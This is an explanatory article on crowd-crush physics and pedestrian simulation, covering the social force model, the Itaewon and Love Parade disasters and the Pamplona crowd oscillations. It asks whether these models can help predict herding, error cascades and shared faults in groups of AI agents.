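# Crowd-crush simulation as a model for collective failures of AI agents

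## Crowd crushes, pedestrian simulation and groups of AI agents

Crowd-crush simulation uses computer models to predict when a crowd of pedestrians will become dense enough to injure or kill people in it. Architects, event planners and safety engineers run these models before a building opens or a festival begins. AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions over several steps, usually using a language model to make the choices. They now also work in groups, and a group can fail even when each agent works well alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Crowd engineers deal with a similar problem, because a crowd can become lethal even when each person in it only wants to reach the other end of a street. Their models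 might therefore help predict how groups of AI agents fail.

### How a crowd crush kills

In a crowd crush, the pressure between bodies packed too densely to move freely injures or kills people. Density, written ρ, is the number of people per square metre. *Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics* (Adrian, Amos and colleagues, 2025) places the critical point where no space remains between people and they lose control of their own movements. From then on, a push travels from body to body, and the pushes of many people add up.

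The usual cause of death is suffocation, because pressure on the torso stops the chest from expanding. In *A Crowd Disaster Study*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2024) think that pressure from front to back is probably deadlier than pressure from the sides, which spares the lungs and rib cage. Victims can die on their feet and fall only when the pressure eases. G. Keith Still, a visiting professor of crowd science at the University of Suffolk, said in an interview quoted by Gulf News that victims lose consciousness after about 30 seconds and asphyxiate after about six minutes.

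A stampede is a mass rush of people, usually sudden and often in one direction, out of fear or desire for something, whereas people in a crush can hardly move. News reports constantly confuse the two, and Adrian and colleagues hold that the vast majority of disasters reported as stampedes were really crushes. *Exploring the Consequences of Crowd Compression Through Physics-Based Simulation* (Sun and Badler, 2018) cites the crowd-safety researcher Fruin for a similar view, that virtually all crowd deaths come from compression, not trampling. Calling a crush a stampede leads people to look for the cause in the victims and their supposed panic, a term that crowd researchers dispute, rather than in the number of people whom somebody let into the space.

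The disaster in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, shows how slowly a crush can build. On 29 October 2022, Halloween crowds entered from both ends of an alley that was on average less than 4 metres wide. Liang, Lee and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the evening from phone data and police records in *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster*. The first caller warned the police at 18:34 that people in the alley might be crushed. At 20:09 another caller reported pushing, falls and injuries. The first report of the crush itself came at 22:15, more than three and a half hours after the first warning. People at the back could not see what was happening further in and had kept pressing forward. Chang and colleagues count at least 159 people dead and 196 injured. They attribute most of the deaths to compression, but note that doctors perform few autopsies after such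 disasters and that the official findings are often not made public.

Liang and colleagues then simulated the alley. Their reconstruction of the disaster gave an average density of 7.57 people per square metre during the crush and a maximum of 9.95. In a second run, they diverted the people heading south to an exit on the north street so that the two streams no longer met in the alley. The density there never rose above 2.86. In a third run, they kept the diversion but increased the number of people entering the area per hour to between 25 and 62 per cent more than in the reconstruction. Even then, the peak pressure was only 499 newtons per metre of width, compared with 1,961 in the reconstruction.

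The comparison between those runs is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The team had no counts of people entering the area, so the program raised the inflow until congestion appeared. The team also set the maximum density at 10 in advance, so the peak of 9.95 partly reflects that choice. The official report placed more than 300 victims within 18.24 square metres, over 16 per square metre, presumably because people had fallen on top of one another. The team names panic among the causes, but they represented it with a curve they drew themselves, rising in steps over the evening, so the simulation could not test whether panic mattered. The simulation does support the conclusion that two opposing streams in one narrow alley were far more dangerous than one.

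### What pedestrian simulation is for

The main use of these programs is to rerun the same evening with one thing changed. *Human Behavior Simulation* (2024), a survey of the field, traces simulations of physical movement to attempts to understand and prevent crowd disasters, and describes early work on how a building's shape and exit layout affect evacuation time. Planners now also use the software for everyday questions. PTV Group, which sells a simulation program, describes a study of what happens when 45,000 visitors leave the arenas in one district of Stockholm within 15 to 30 minutes, including how to close the metro entrances once the platforms are full.

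Analysing how the people on board would get off is now a routine part of passenger ship design. Under the *Revised Guidelines on evacuation analyses for new and existing passenger ships* (2016) from IMO, the UN's shipping agency, designers must do this for passenger ships built from 2020 on. Mauro, Marinò and Bucci, writing on early ship design, explain that the analysis is meant to find where people would jam and to keep the whole evacuation within the permitted time.

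Simulation can also help set the capacity of a space, but capacity has more than one meaning. *A Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics* (Adrian, Amos and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes how many people can stand in a space, how many can be in it and still walk, and how many can pass through each metre of a doorway's width in a sustained flow. A hall can be well within its standing capacity while its only exit is overloaded.

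Lovreglio, Ronchi and Kinsey, in *An Online Survey of Pedestrian Evacuation Model Usage and Users*, counted 72 evacuation models in use. The usual approaches fall into three families, which differ in what the computer keeps track of:

- **Models of individuals** follow each pedestrian's position and speed. In the best known, the social force model, every simulated pedestrian accelerates towards a goal while neighbours and walls push it away. Other models skip the forces and compute a velocity that avoids collisions.
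- **Grid models**, or cellular automata, divide the floor into cells and time into steps. A rule sets the next state of each cell from the states of the cells around it. They too can follow single pedestrians, but in much coarser space.
- **Fluid models** drop the individuals and compute how density and flow change from place to place, much as an engineer would for water in a channel. The Itaewon simulation belongs here.

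All of these models have trouble with the dense conditions that make crowds deadly. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi, 2025) reviews models of individuals and fluid models and judges both adequate at low and medium densities, where people steer around one another. Once bodies press together, the outcome depends on balance, falls and how force passes through a torso, and a pedestrian represented as a flat circle cannot fall over. Simulations are therefore better at predicting where and when density will rise than what happens to people afterwards, but predicting the rise is often enough for a planner who wants to prevent a crush.

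### What a multi-agent deployment is

A multi-agent deployment consists of many AI agents that read one another's output or draw on the same resources. Reid and colleagues describe deployments within a company, where one agent handles new hires, another sets up their computer access and a third puts them on the payroll, and each depends on the others. Some deployments have a central agent that splits up a job and assigns the parts. In others, the agents communicate freely, or each department runs its own agent and the agents interact only where their work overlaps.

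A much looser example from 2026 is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test environment modelled on it, in which language-model agents read a shared news feed. Each item has a position and a number of likes, and the researchers can change either to see whether the agents' choices change too.

Agents in such deployments affect one another in several ways, most of which have no equivalent in the pushing within a crowd. The simplest is by sending messages. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, an agent managing an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. Agents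 also influence each other through shared records, such as a news feed or a common file, where one agent leaves information that others read later without any direct contact. They copy outputs, taking a figure or a piece of code from another agent and building on it. They also use up shared resources, so two agents that never exchange messages still interact if both spend from the same budget or call the same overloaded service.

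### Herding, spreading errors and shared faults

Three relevant kinds of collective failure can look identical from outside, with many agents all doing the same wrong thing.

Herding means choosing an action because others chose it, against one's own evidence or without any. Reid and colleagues, who call it conformity bias, write that each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the rest, so a group can reach a firm consensus on a claim that no member was confident of at the start. In their example, a panel of agents is planning a product launch. One argues early for social media, the others agree, and none of them mentions the trade shows that would have suited the market better.

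An error can also spread without any majority to follow, when one agent's mistake becomes another's starting point. In a second invented case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders material for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Each of these three agents does its own job correctly but relies on the wrong figure, and the cost grows at every step. Both herding and the spread of errors can produce a cascade, a chain in which each choice or error makes the next one of the same kind more likely.

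In a shared fault, many agents make the same error at once because they have the same model, prompt, data or tool, even if they have no contact with each other. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that uses five variants of one language model to detect fraud. The model consistently misreads a new kind of fraud, so all five agents pass it as legitimate, and the company takes their agreement as confirmation. Buying the agents from different suppliers may not solve the problem, because different models often share training data and methods.

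One way to tell the failures apart is to cut the links between the agents and run them again. If the agents still all choose the same thing, they share a fault, or at least a preference. If they no longer agree, they were influencing each other, and the next question is whether they were responding to how many others had chosen something or to the content they received. This takes care. In the news feed of Pierucci and colleagues, for example, agents that all pick the top item might be following the likes, or they might simply favour whatever comes first, which they would do even with no other agent present.

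These failures need different remedies. Hiding the agents' votes from one another until all have voted should reduce herding, but it won't fix a fault they share. An agent that checks forecasts before they are used for purchasing could stop the mistaken figure of 105,000 from reaching purchasing, unless it runs on the same model and misreads the same chart.

### What could carry over from crowds to agents

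The question of whether a crowd model can predict such failures is really three questions, and the answers need not agree.

The most ambitious version of the comparison would reuse the equations of crowd simulation for AI agents. These equations contain distances, speeds, body sizes and forces, which software agents don't have, so each quantity would need a measurable substitute that behaves in the same way. If such substitutes existed, decades of results about crowds would apply to agents more or less directly.

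A more modest version of the analogy borrows only the rule by which individuals copy one another. Some models of escaping crowds include a parameter for how much a pedestrian follows neighbours instead of choosing a direction alone. The same idea can apply to agents without bodies, provided they respond to the choices of others in some regular way, which has to be tested by experiment. It is relevant mainly to herding, and is of little use for a case such as five fraud detectors that never see each other's verdicts.

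The least demanding version keeps only the method, which is to measure how individuals behave, simulate many of them together, and look for the threshold at which the group's behaviour changes. Pierucci and colleagues propose something close to this for AI agents. They would name a risk, write down local rules that might be sufficient to produce it, run agents under those rules to see whether it appears, test ways of preventing it, and compare the results with data from real deployments. They also point out that the designer of a deployment can decide who sees whose output, in what order agents act and what they remember, whereas the designer of a stadium cannot change human eyesight or memory.

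Their method comes from social science, such as Thomas Schelling's model of how mild preferences about neighbours can produce strongly segregated cities, rather than from pedestrian simulation. If only the working method carries over, crowd simulation is one precedent among several, and its lesson is mostly practical, namely how to turn a simulated threshold into a limit on how many may enter.

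## How the social force model simulates an escaping crowd

The social force model treats walking as a problem in mechanics. At every small time step, the computer adds up the forces on each simulated pedestrian and calculates how that person's velocity changes. *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), by the physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár, proposed the model and used the word "force" loosely. A social force measures how strongly a person wants to speed up, slow down or turn. The person then changes their own motion, without being physically pushed.

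In the earlier social force model, simulated pedestrians always kept enough distance to avoid touching, so nobody could be crushed. On a wide walkway, those heading the same way formed lanes without any plan, and at a narrow door two opposing groups took turns going through. To simulate an emergency, Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (2000), kept the social forces and added physical forces between bodies that press together. By "panic" they meant that people move much faster than normal, push, and do what others do.

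### The forces on one pedestrian

The model gives everyone the same mass and the same constants, and only body width varies. For any one pedestrian, the equation of motion is

m · dv/dt = m · (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ f (other people) + Σ f (walls)

and the force f from one other person is

f = [A · exp((r − d)/B) + k · g] u + κ · g · Δv s

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2000 model |
|---|---|---|
| m | mass of the pedestrian | 80 kg |
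| v | actual velocity | computed at each step |
| v₀ | desired speed | 0.6 m/s relaxed, 1 m/s normal, up to 1.5 m/s nervous, 5 m/s or more in an escape |
| e | desired direction | set by the route |
| τ | time needed to adjust speed | 0.5 s |
| r | the two people's radii added together | 0.5 to 0.7 m |
| d | distance between their centres | computed |
| A | strength of the repulsion | 2,000 N |
| B | distance over which the repulsion fades | 0.08 m |
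| g | overlap of the two bodies: r − d if they touch, otherwise 0 | computed |
| k | stiffness of the bodies | 120,000 kg/s² |
| κ | strength of the sliding friction | 240,000 kg/(m·s) |
| u | direction from the neighbour towards the pedestrian | computed |
| s | sideways direction, at right angles to u | computed |
| Δv | the neighbour's sideways speed minus the pedestrian's own | computed |

The term m(v₀e − v)/τ is the force that drives a person towards their desired speed. It is zero when they are already walking at the speed and in the direction they want, and it grows as others slow them down. A person starting from rest on an empty floor reaches about 86 per cent of the desired speed within one second.

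The term with A and B is the repulsion at a distance, which represents people's dislike of getting too close. It equals 2,000 N when two bodies just touch and shrinks to 37 per cent of its value with every further 8 cm between them. The other two terms are zero until the bodies meet. The body force, k · g, resists compression and pushes the two people apart. The sliding friction, κ · g · Δv, resists their movement past each other and grows with how hard they press together and how fast they slide. Walls act on people in the same way but do not move.

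The 1995 model gave half weight to anything outside a pedestrian's field of view. The 2000 equation drops this weighting, so a person behind repels as strongly as a person in front. This is psychologically doubtful, since people react little to strangers behind them, but it lets a push from the rear travel forward through the crowd.

Only some of the model's constants were chosen to match measurements. The mass is that of an average football fan. Helbing and colleagues chose A and B to reproduce the distance people normally keep and a measured flow of 0.73 persons per second through a door 1 metre wide. They cite no measurement for k and κ, which determine the contact forces, and write that they could find no suitable data on escape panics to test the model quantitatively. A and B are also uncertain. In their review *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics*, Helbing and Johansson (2013)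 fitted a repulsion of similar form to videos of pedestrians and found that many combinations of A and B fit almost equally well.

The force analogy has limits. Schadschneider, Klingsch and colleagues note in *Evacuation Dynamics* (2008) that a straightforward use of such equations can make a pedestrian walk backwards, or faster than they want to, because the forces add up. Helbing and Johansson consider the approach suitable where people move through a continuous space, react more or less automatically, and combine separate influences roughly by addition. They mention that the space could be a scale of opinions instead of a floor. Anyone applying the equations to something other than walking would have to show that these conditions hold there too.

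### Two people, and then a queue

If a person wants to walk past someone standing still at 1.5 m/s but has come to a stop, the walker's drive is 80 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 240 N. With a gap of 0.1 m between them, the repulsion is 2,000 × exp(−0.1/0.08), or about 573 N, which is more than twice the drive and pushes the walker back. The two forces balance at a gap of about 17 cm. Even someone who wants to run at 5 m/s, with a drive of 800 N, would come to rest about 7 cm short of contact.

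If the two bodies overlap by 0.05 m, which represents compression in the model, the repulsion rises to about 3,740 N and the body force adds 120,000 × 0.05 = 6,000 N. If they also slide past each other at only 0.1 m/s, friction adds 1,200 N sideways, five times the driving force of the person trying to get through. This much overlap is an extreme case. The model counts a person as injured once the forces pressing on the body, divided by its circumference, exceed 1,600 N per metre. For a person 0.6 m across, the body force alone comes to nearly twice that.

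One person walking into another can't produce such an overlap, but a crowd can, because the drives of its members add up. In a single-file queue against a locked door, the person at the front bears everyone's drive, including their own. It takes 2,000 N to bring that person into contact with the door. Nine people who want to walk at 1.5 m/s supply that much force together, as do three who want to run at 5 m/s. Greater haste therefore has much the same effect as a larger crowd, and both cause friction that is absent in an orderly crowd.

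### Two hundred people at one door

The best-known simulation from 2000 puts 200 people in a room 15 metres square with a single exit 1 metre wide. At normal desired speeds, they leave in a steady stream. When the desired speed exceeds 1.5 m/s, the stream breaks up. Much like grains in a funnel, people wedge together in an arch that blocks the doorway, the arch gives way, a group gets out, and a new arch forms.

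These blockages produce the "faster is slower" effect, in which a crowd takes longer to leave because everyone is trying to leave faster. According to figures quoted in *Discrete Element Crowd Model for Pedestrian Evacuation Through an Exit* (2015), the 200 people left soonest, in about 150 seconds, when their desired speed was 1.5 m/s. At 5 m/s they took about 200 seconds, so the flow through the door fell from roughly 1.3 people per second to 1. Beyond about 5 m/s, some of the simulated people were also injured, stopped moving and became obstacles for the rest.

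Helbing and colleagues attribute the effect to the combination of a bottleneck and strong friction between people. In an open crowd far from any wall, friction does not slow people down on average because it only evens out differences in speed between neighbours, but at a door it locks them together. Later simulations support this account. In *A re-examination of the role of friction* (2018), making friction ten times as strong left the shape of the curve intact but made evacuation take about nine times as long at high desired speeds. The review *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems* reports that the effect also appears when friction changes gradually with distance instead of starting abruptly at contact.

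The effect holds only up to a certain speed, however. In *Beyond the "faster is slower" effect* (2017), Sticco, Cornes and colleagues simulated 225 people leaving a room 20 metres square through a door 1.2 metres wide, at desired speeds up to 20 m/s. Evacuation took longer as the desired speed rose from about 2 to 8 m/s, then became quicker again at higher speeds. They tracked the "blocking cluster", the smallest chain of touching people that joins one side of the door to the other. Above 4 m/s, these clusters caused nearly all of the delay. Above 8 m/s, blockages lasting more than 0.3 seconds became rarer, because the pressure was great enough to force someone out of the middle of the arch. When they reduced the arch to two fixed people with a third wedged between them, the third took as long to break free at 11.25 m/s as at 1.75 m/s.

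Nobody runs at 20 m/s, but the reversal also occurs at speeds people can reach. When Sticco and colleagues enlarged the crowd to 529 and then 961 people, it began at lower desired speeds, as expected if pressure causes it. For a still larger crowd, *Microscopic dynamics of the evacuation phenomena* (2020) timed the first 7,000 people to leave and found that evacuation was quickest at a desired speed of 1.2 m/s and slowest at 5 m/s. In *Pedestrian evacuations with imitation of cooperative behavior* (2024), the turning point was about 4.5 m/s. That paper warns that pressure in this range is so high that wounded and fallen people may obstruct the exit. The equations leave this out, so the simulated gain in speed does not justify letting a crowd push harder.

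The same paper also varied the repulsion between people, which represents how much distance they try to keep. When the repulsion was already weak, weakening it further slowed evacuation, which the paper calls the "incautious is slower" effect. Haste and lack of caution each slow evacuation by bringing people into contact at the door.

All these runs show that "faster is slower" follows reliably from the equations, although the range of speeds at which it occurs varies with the room, the door and the size of the crowd. They cannot show that real people behave this way, because they all start from much the same assumptions about friction. Experiments with people and animals at doors are a better test of that. *Discrete Element Crowd Model for Pedestrian Evacuation Through an Exit* used a somewhat different model of contact forces and found that a crowd with a desired speed above 1.6 m/s could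 jam completely and stay jammed.

In the simulations from 2000, widening the middle of a 3-metre-wide corridor lowered the crowd's average speed along it by about 20 per cent. People spread out into the extra space, tried to overtake, and then had to squeeze back into the stream where the corridor narrowed again. But a column placed off-centre in front of an exit improved the outflow.

### Delay and impatience

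So far, everyone's desired speed has been fixed in advance. Helbing and colleagues also let it rise with waiting. They measure a person's impatience on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the hoped-for speed that the person has failed to achieve:

impatience = 1 − (average speed so far ÷ speed originally desired)

desired speed now = (1 − impatience) × original desired speed + impatience × maximum desired speed

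Someone who wanted to walk at 1 m/s but has averaged only 0.25 m/s has an impatience of 0.75. If the maximum desired speed is 5 m/s, this person now wants to move at 4 m/s. At a crowded door, this causes more pushing, longer blockages and a lower average speed, which raises impatience again.

The loop runs away only when the crowd tries to move faster than about 1.5 m/s. Below that speed, trying to move a little faster gets people out sooner, and the shorter wait calms them down. Because trying harder above that speed lengthens the wait, a small disturbance can push an orderly crowd into a slowdown that keeps getting worse without any further cause. Helbing and colleagues give the example of a few people walking against the stream, who delay those behind them. The people held up cannot see why everything has stopped. The advice that follows is to build wide exits and keep opposing streams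 apart.

Helbing and Johansson call the result "phantom panic", a disaster without any serious reason, and cite the Moscow stadium disaster of 1982, in which fans turned back after a late goal. Schadschneider and colleagues list the same disaster among those where the building was too small for the number of people using it. The two explanations are compatible, since the feedback requires a bottleneck, but they identify different causes. The model's impatience rule is also an assumption about how people react to waiting, so the simulation shows only what would happen if they reacted that way.

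### Searching and copying in a smoky room

In all the simulations described so far, people know where the exit is. For those who do not, the model needs a rule for choosing a direction, and this is where the follow weight p comes in. A pedestrian combines their own direction with the average direction of the neighbours:

e = Norm[(1 − p) × own direction + p × average direction of neighbours]

"Norm" means the result is rescaled to length 1, so it gives only a direction. With p = 0 a person ignores everyone else, and with p = 1 they only follow others. Suppose someone wants to go east while all their neighbours head north. With p = 0.5 this person goes north-east, and with p = 0.8 almost due north. Copying is strong only when the neighbours agree. If half of them head north and half south, their directions cancel out and the person still goes east for any p below 1.

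The test case is a smoke-filled room, 15 metres square, with 90 people and two exits, each 1.5 metres wide, that nobody can see. Everyone starts in a random direction at a desired speed of 5 m/s and takes account of neighbours within 5 metres. For someone in the middle of the room, that is about 30 people at the start. Anyone who hits a wall bounces off, and anyone who comes within 2 metres of an exit gets out. Helbing and colleagues counted how many people escaped within 30 seconds at different values of p.

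More people escaped at an intermediate level of copying than at either extreme. When nobody copied, each person found an exit only by accident. When everyone copied strongly, the crowd moved as a block, most of it jammed at one of the exits, and the other exit went largely unused. A caption to the videos by Helbing and colleagues, on the page *Simulating escape panic*, describes this second case: "Following neighbours all the time is a trap". Helbing and colleagues explain the advantage of the intermediate level as a division of labour, in which independent searchers discover the exits and copying spreads the discovery.

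The copying rule is cruder than this explanation suggests, because it averages all neighbours equally. A follower therefore cannot tell a person who has found the door from one who is guessing. The best value of p presumably depends on the number of exits and on how far people can see, so simulating one room cannot determine it. The bouncing is also artificial. In an experiment that Helbing and Johansson describe, people wearing eye masks mostly walked until they met a wall and then felt their way along it. According to the 2000 paper, if simulated people did that, strong copying should also cause jams, and independent searchers should get in one another's way when they meet.

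Helbing and colleagues call p the "panic parameter" and treat a high value as a sign of panic. Schadschneider and colleagues object that researchers rarely define panic or herding and that selfish, irrational behaviour is uncommon in real evacuations, though they consider it natural for people to follow others when smoke hides the exits. The formula can be used under either view because it describes how much a person copies others, whatever the motive. It also acts on the direction e before any force does, so it is the easiest part of the model to use outside physical crowds.

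### Walkers that leave a trace

Grid models produce a similar result with a different method. The first of this type, which Burstedde, Klauck and colleagues described in *Simulation of pedestrian dynamics using a 2-dimensional cellular automaton* (2001), divides the floor into cells 40 cm square. Each cell has room for one person, and everyone moves at most one cell in each step of about 0.3 seconds. Walkers leave a trace on the cell they have just left, and others prefer cells with a stronger trace instead of reacting to distant neighbours. The trace spreads to nearby cells and fades. The idea comes from insects that mark the way to food with a chemical. *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation*, by Helbing, Molnár and Schweitzer, had earlier used decaying footprints to simulate how paths form across open ground.

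The trace in the grid model saves much computation. Doubling the crowd only doubles the work, whereas in the social force model it quadruples the number of pairs to check, because every person may interact with every other. The trace also doesn't pass through walls, so people close together on opposite sides of a wall don't influence each other.

Kirchner and Schadschneider, in *Simulation of evacuation processes using a bionics-inspired cellular automaton model* (2002), used such a grid to study copying. Their walkers feel two attractions. One, with strength k_S, draws them towards the exit and represents how well they know the building. The other, with strength k_D, draws them towards the trace. The probability of stepping onto a free neighbouring cell is proportional to

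exp(k_D × trace) × exp(k_S × closeness to the exit)

With k_D = 0.4, for example, a person is about seven times as likely to choose a cell with five extra units of trace as an equally close cell without them. The ratio k_D/k_S has much the same effect as the follow weight p.

The simulation had 1,116 walkers in a room of 63 by 63 cells with an exit one cell wide, and results were averaged over 500 runs for each setting. When walkers had a moderate idea of where the exit was (k_S = 0.4), a little copying shortened the evacuation, but a lot lengthened it again. Copying hardly helped when they knew the way well. The benefit also disappeared when they knew almost nothing, because the traces then came from people wandering at random. Copying therefore helps only when some people in the crowd have useful information that others lack. With weak copying, longer-lasting traces shortened the evacuation,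 but with strong copying they confused people who already had a good idea of the way.

In the standard version, only walkers who move leave a trace, so the trace marks places where people are getting through. Kirchner and Schadschneider also tried having everyone leave a trace at every step, even when stuck. The trace was then strongest in the jam at the door, and any attraction to it slowed the evacuation, while a slight tendency to avoid it helped. Whether copying others is useful therefore depends on whether people see them succeeding or only see where they are.

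The basic grid rules don't include friction. When several walkers try to enter the same cell, one moves in and the others wait. Schadschneider and colleagues describe a refinement in which, with a certain probability, none of them moves, as when people block each other in a doorway. This change makes the clogging much more realistic and can greatly affect how long an evacuation takes.

### Crowds as a fluid

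Fluid models, such as the one used for the Itaewon alley, rest on a piece of bookkeeping, the continuity equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

Here J is the flow, which equals the density ρ times the velocity. The density at a place rises when more people arrive than leave. If 12 people a second walk into an area of 10 square metres and 10 a second walk out, the density rises by 0.2 people per square metre every second. In ten seconds it can rise from 4 people per square metre, which is crowded, to 6, which is dangerous.

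The equation needs a rule for how fast people walk and where they go. Early models took this rule from the physics of gases and liquids, but Schadschneider and colleagues note that when people meet, only their number is conserved, not their energy or momentum. In the model of the engineer Roger Hughes, which *Dynamic Traffic Assignment using the Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram* (2018) reviews, walking speed depends only on the local density, and people head in the direction that makes the rest of their journey easiest, avoiding dense areas. *The Hughes model for pedestrian dynamics and congestion modelling* (2016) repeats his description of such a crowd as a "thinking fluid". In the simplest version, speed falls linearly with density, from its maximum on an empty floor to zero at the greatest possible density. The flow is then highest at half that density, and above that each additional person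 reduces the number who get through.

Such a model can simulate a whole festival site with little computation and show where density will build up. But it cannot show a few people forming an arch that blocks a door, because it does not represent individuals. It also cannot represent the dilemma of the smoky room, because Hughes assumes that the crowd always knows the best way out, taking congestion into account, so nobody has a reason to copy a neighbour.

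## What measured crowds and evacuation experiments show

Very dense crowds are hard to study because researchers cannot safely create them. Experiments with volunteers stop well short of dangerous pressure, and footage of real disasters is usually short and filmed from a poor angle. The best measurements come from an annual event that gets extremely crowded but has so far ended safely.

### Hundreds of people moving in circles

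The San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, opens at noon on 6 July in a square of about 50 by 20 metres, where more than 5,000 people gather beforehand. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the crowd from nearby balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Software located people's heads, and its counts differed from manual ones by less than 5 per cent. The 2019 images were too poor for counting, so the densities come from the other three years. The team measured movement by comparing small patches of successive video frames, a technique from fluid mechanics. They focused on the hour before noon, when no outside signal coordinated the crowd.

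During that hour the average density rose steadily to almost 6 people per square metre, with up to 9 in places. The crowd moved only slightly until the density reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, about half an hour before noon. Its movement then began to increase, with sudden bursts. Hundreds of people drifted in the same direction at once, and that direction kept turning, so each person followed a rough circle and came back near the starting point after about 18 seconds. The crowd's speed did not rise and fall in this rhythm, as it would have if people had been swaying back and forth and stopping at each end of a swing. The tracks of individual heads also showed circling and no swaying.

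The 18-second rhythm depends on the enclosure and is not a fixed property of the people in it. No movement of a single human body takes that long, and when a security team split the crowd in two after the opening, both halves kept circling, but faster. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency was inversely proportional to the width of the space, which was 23.1 metres before the split and about 10 metres for each half after it. By that rule, one circle in a space 10 metres wide takes just under 8 seconds.

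Clockwise and anticlockwise circles were equally common, and the areas turning each way shifted around the square. A shared habit, such as dodging to the right, would have favoured one direction. People also did not seem to be causing the motion on purpose. Above the critical density, the team saw no sign of anyone actively pushing inside the crowd, and people tried to protect themselves from the motion. At the entrances, however, hundreds of latecomers kept pressing inwards, so outside forces were still acting on the crowd.

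The films also show a problem with fluid models such as Hughes's, which calculate walking speed from local density. In the Pamplona crowd, local speed and local density were unrelated, so the rule these models depend on fails in the conditions where crowds become dangerous.

### A theory with no psychology in it

To explain the circling, Gu and colleagues treat the crowd as one continuous body and apply Newton's second law to it. In words, and per unit of mass, their first equation is

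acceleration = push of the feet against the ground − drag − resistance of the surrounding bodies and walls

The push has an equation of its own, because it changes as the crowd moves:

change in push = reinforcement along the direction of motion − gradual fading + rotation away from the direction of motion

Reinforcement means that a crowd already moving one way pushes itself further that way. The rotation turns the push sideways without changing its strength. The motion follows the push while the push keeps turning away from the motion, so the two rotate together in whichever direction they happened to start.

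This happens only if the reinforcement exceeds a critical strength, which equals the drag plus the stiffness of the confinement divided by the rate at which the push fades. Any movement dies away below that value, but above it a small disturbance grows into a lasting circular motion.

Neither equation includes assumptions about what people feel, want or think. The team started with the simplest terms possible for a crowd with no preferred place, direction or sense of rotation, and kept those needed to produce stable circles. Their simulations reproduced the sudden onset, the even split between clockwise and anticlockwise motion, and the slower circling in larger spaces. The explanation does not require fear or imitation, though some people in the square may well have been frightened or copying others.

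Despite this success, the theory is incomplete. The films guided the choice of terms, so the match with the films is not an independent test. The critical density of 4 people per square metre comes from measurement, and the equations do not derive it from the properties of bodies. Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025) notes that the physical origin of the rotation term is still unclear. Gu and colleagues write that the push combines physical and cognitive aspects of how people interact with the ground.

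The missing mechanism may be the effort to stay upright. In *When legs and bodies synchronize*, Chatagnon, Chraibi and colleagues (2026) simulate each person as an upper body and a pair of legs. Once the upper body is no longer above the feet, it tips further, and the legs step to catch up. Neighbours' upper bodies repel one another, and so do their legs. When the bodies tipped faster than the legs recovered, the whole crowd began to move in synchronised circles, each taking about 12 seconds. With quicker recovery and faster movement, waves ran through the crowd instead, much like those filmed at an Oasis concert in 2005.

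This simulation includes no fear or imitation, which supports a physical explanation. But it has no walls (anyone who leaves on one side comes back in on the other), so it does not yet explain why the walls in Pamplona affected the rhythm.

### The Love Parade

At the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, 21 people died and more than 500 were injured at the main entrance. Researchers had described the crowd's motion there as turbulent. Gu and colleagues analysed footage the organiser had released and found the same circling as in Pamplona, at a density of about 8 people per square metre. The frequency of the circling matched the rule for a space 11 metres wide.

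This comparison matters because it comes from a real disaster, but the evidence is thin. There are only two clips, lasting 102 and 25 seconds, and the team could not correct for the camera's perspective in either. They estimated the density from a single frame of the shorter clip, using people's shoulders for scale. By the rule from Pamplona, a circle in that space takes about 8.5 seconds, so the shorter clip covers only about three circles. The footage makes it likely that the same kind of motion preceded the disaster, but it cannot show that the motion caused the deaths.

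Circling alone is not enough to kill people. Physics Today reports that nobody has recorded a serious injury at the Pamplona ceremony in over a century, although parts of the square become as dense as the crowd in Duisburg. A group of several hundred people can weigh more than 10 tonnes, and nobody in it can stop it from slamming into a wall. In Pamplona, side streets may relieve the pressure, whereas the people in Duisburg were in a narrow entrance with few ways out. A confined crowd starts to move people against their will at four people per square metre, but whether anyone dies also depends on the surroundings. The circles begin smaller than the width of a person, so cameras might detect them in time for organisers to act.

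Crowds of similar density can also move in other ways. Schadschneider and colleagues report stop-and-go waves on the Jamarat Bridge near Mecca during the 2006 pilgrimage, at about 7 people per square metre. The waves travelled backwards through the crowd every 45 seconds for 20 minutes. The pilgrims were all walking in one direction, while the people in Pamplona were waiting.

### How a push travels from person to person

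*Forward propagation of a push through a row of people* (Feldmann and Adrian, 2023) studied how force passes from one body to the next, which films from above cannot show. Five volunteers stood in a line, and an experimenter swung a punching bag into the back of the last one. A sensor on the bag measured the impulse (the force added up over the time of contact, in newton-seconds), and motion-capture suits recorded how each person moved. The analysis covers 97 pushes.

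When five volunteers stood in a row as close together as possible, even the weakest push moved all of them. At elbow distance, a push needed more than 75 newton-seconds to reach the front of the row, and at arm's length it needed about 90. A push of 100 newton-seconds travelled at roughly 2.3 metres per second when people had their arms down, and at about 3.1 metres per second when they held their arms up and already touched the person in front.

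The volunteers considered elbow distance the most dangerous, and the strongest impulses also reached the wall in front of the row at that distance. Feldmann and Adrian suspect that people standing this far apart have room to pick up speed but too little room to take a step and recover. More space between people is therefore not always safer, at least over such short distances.

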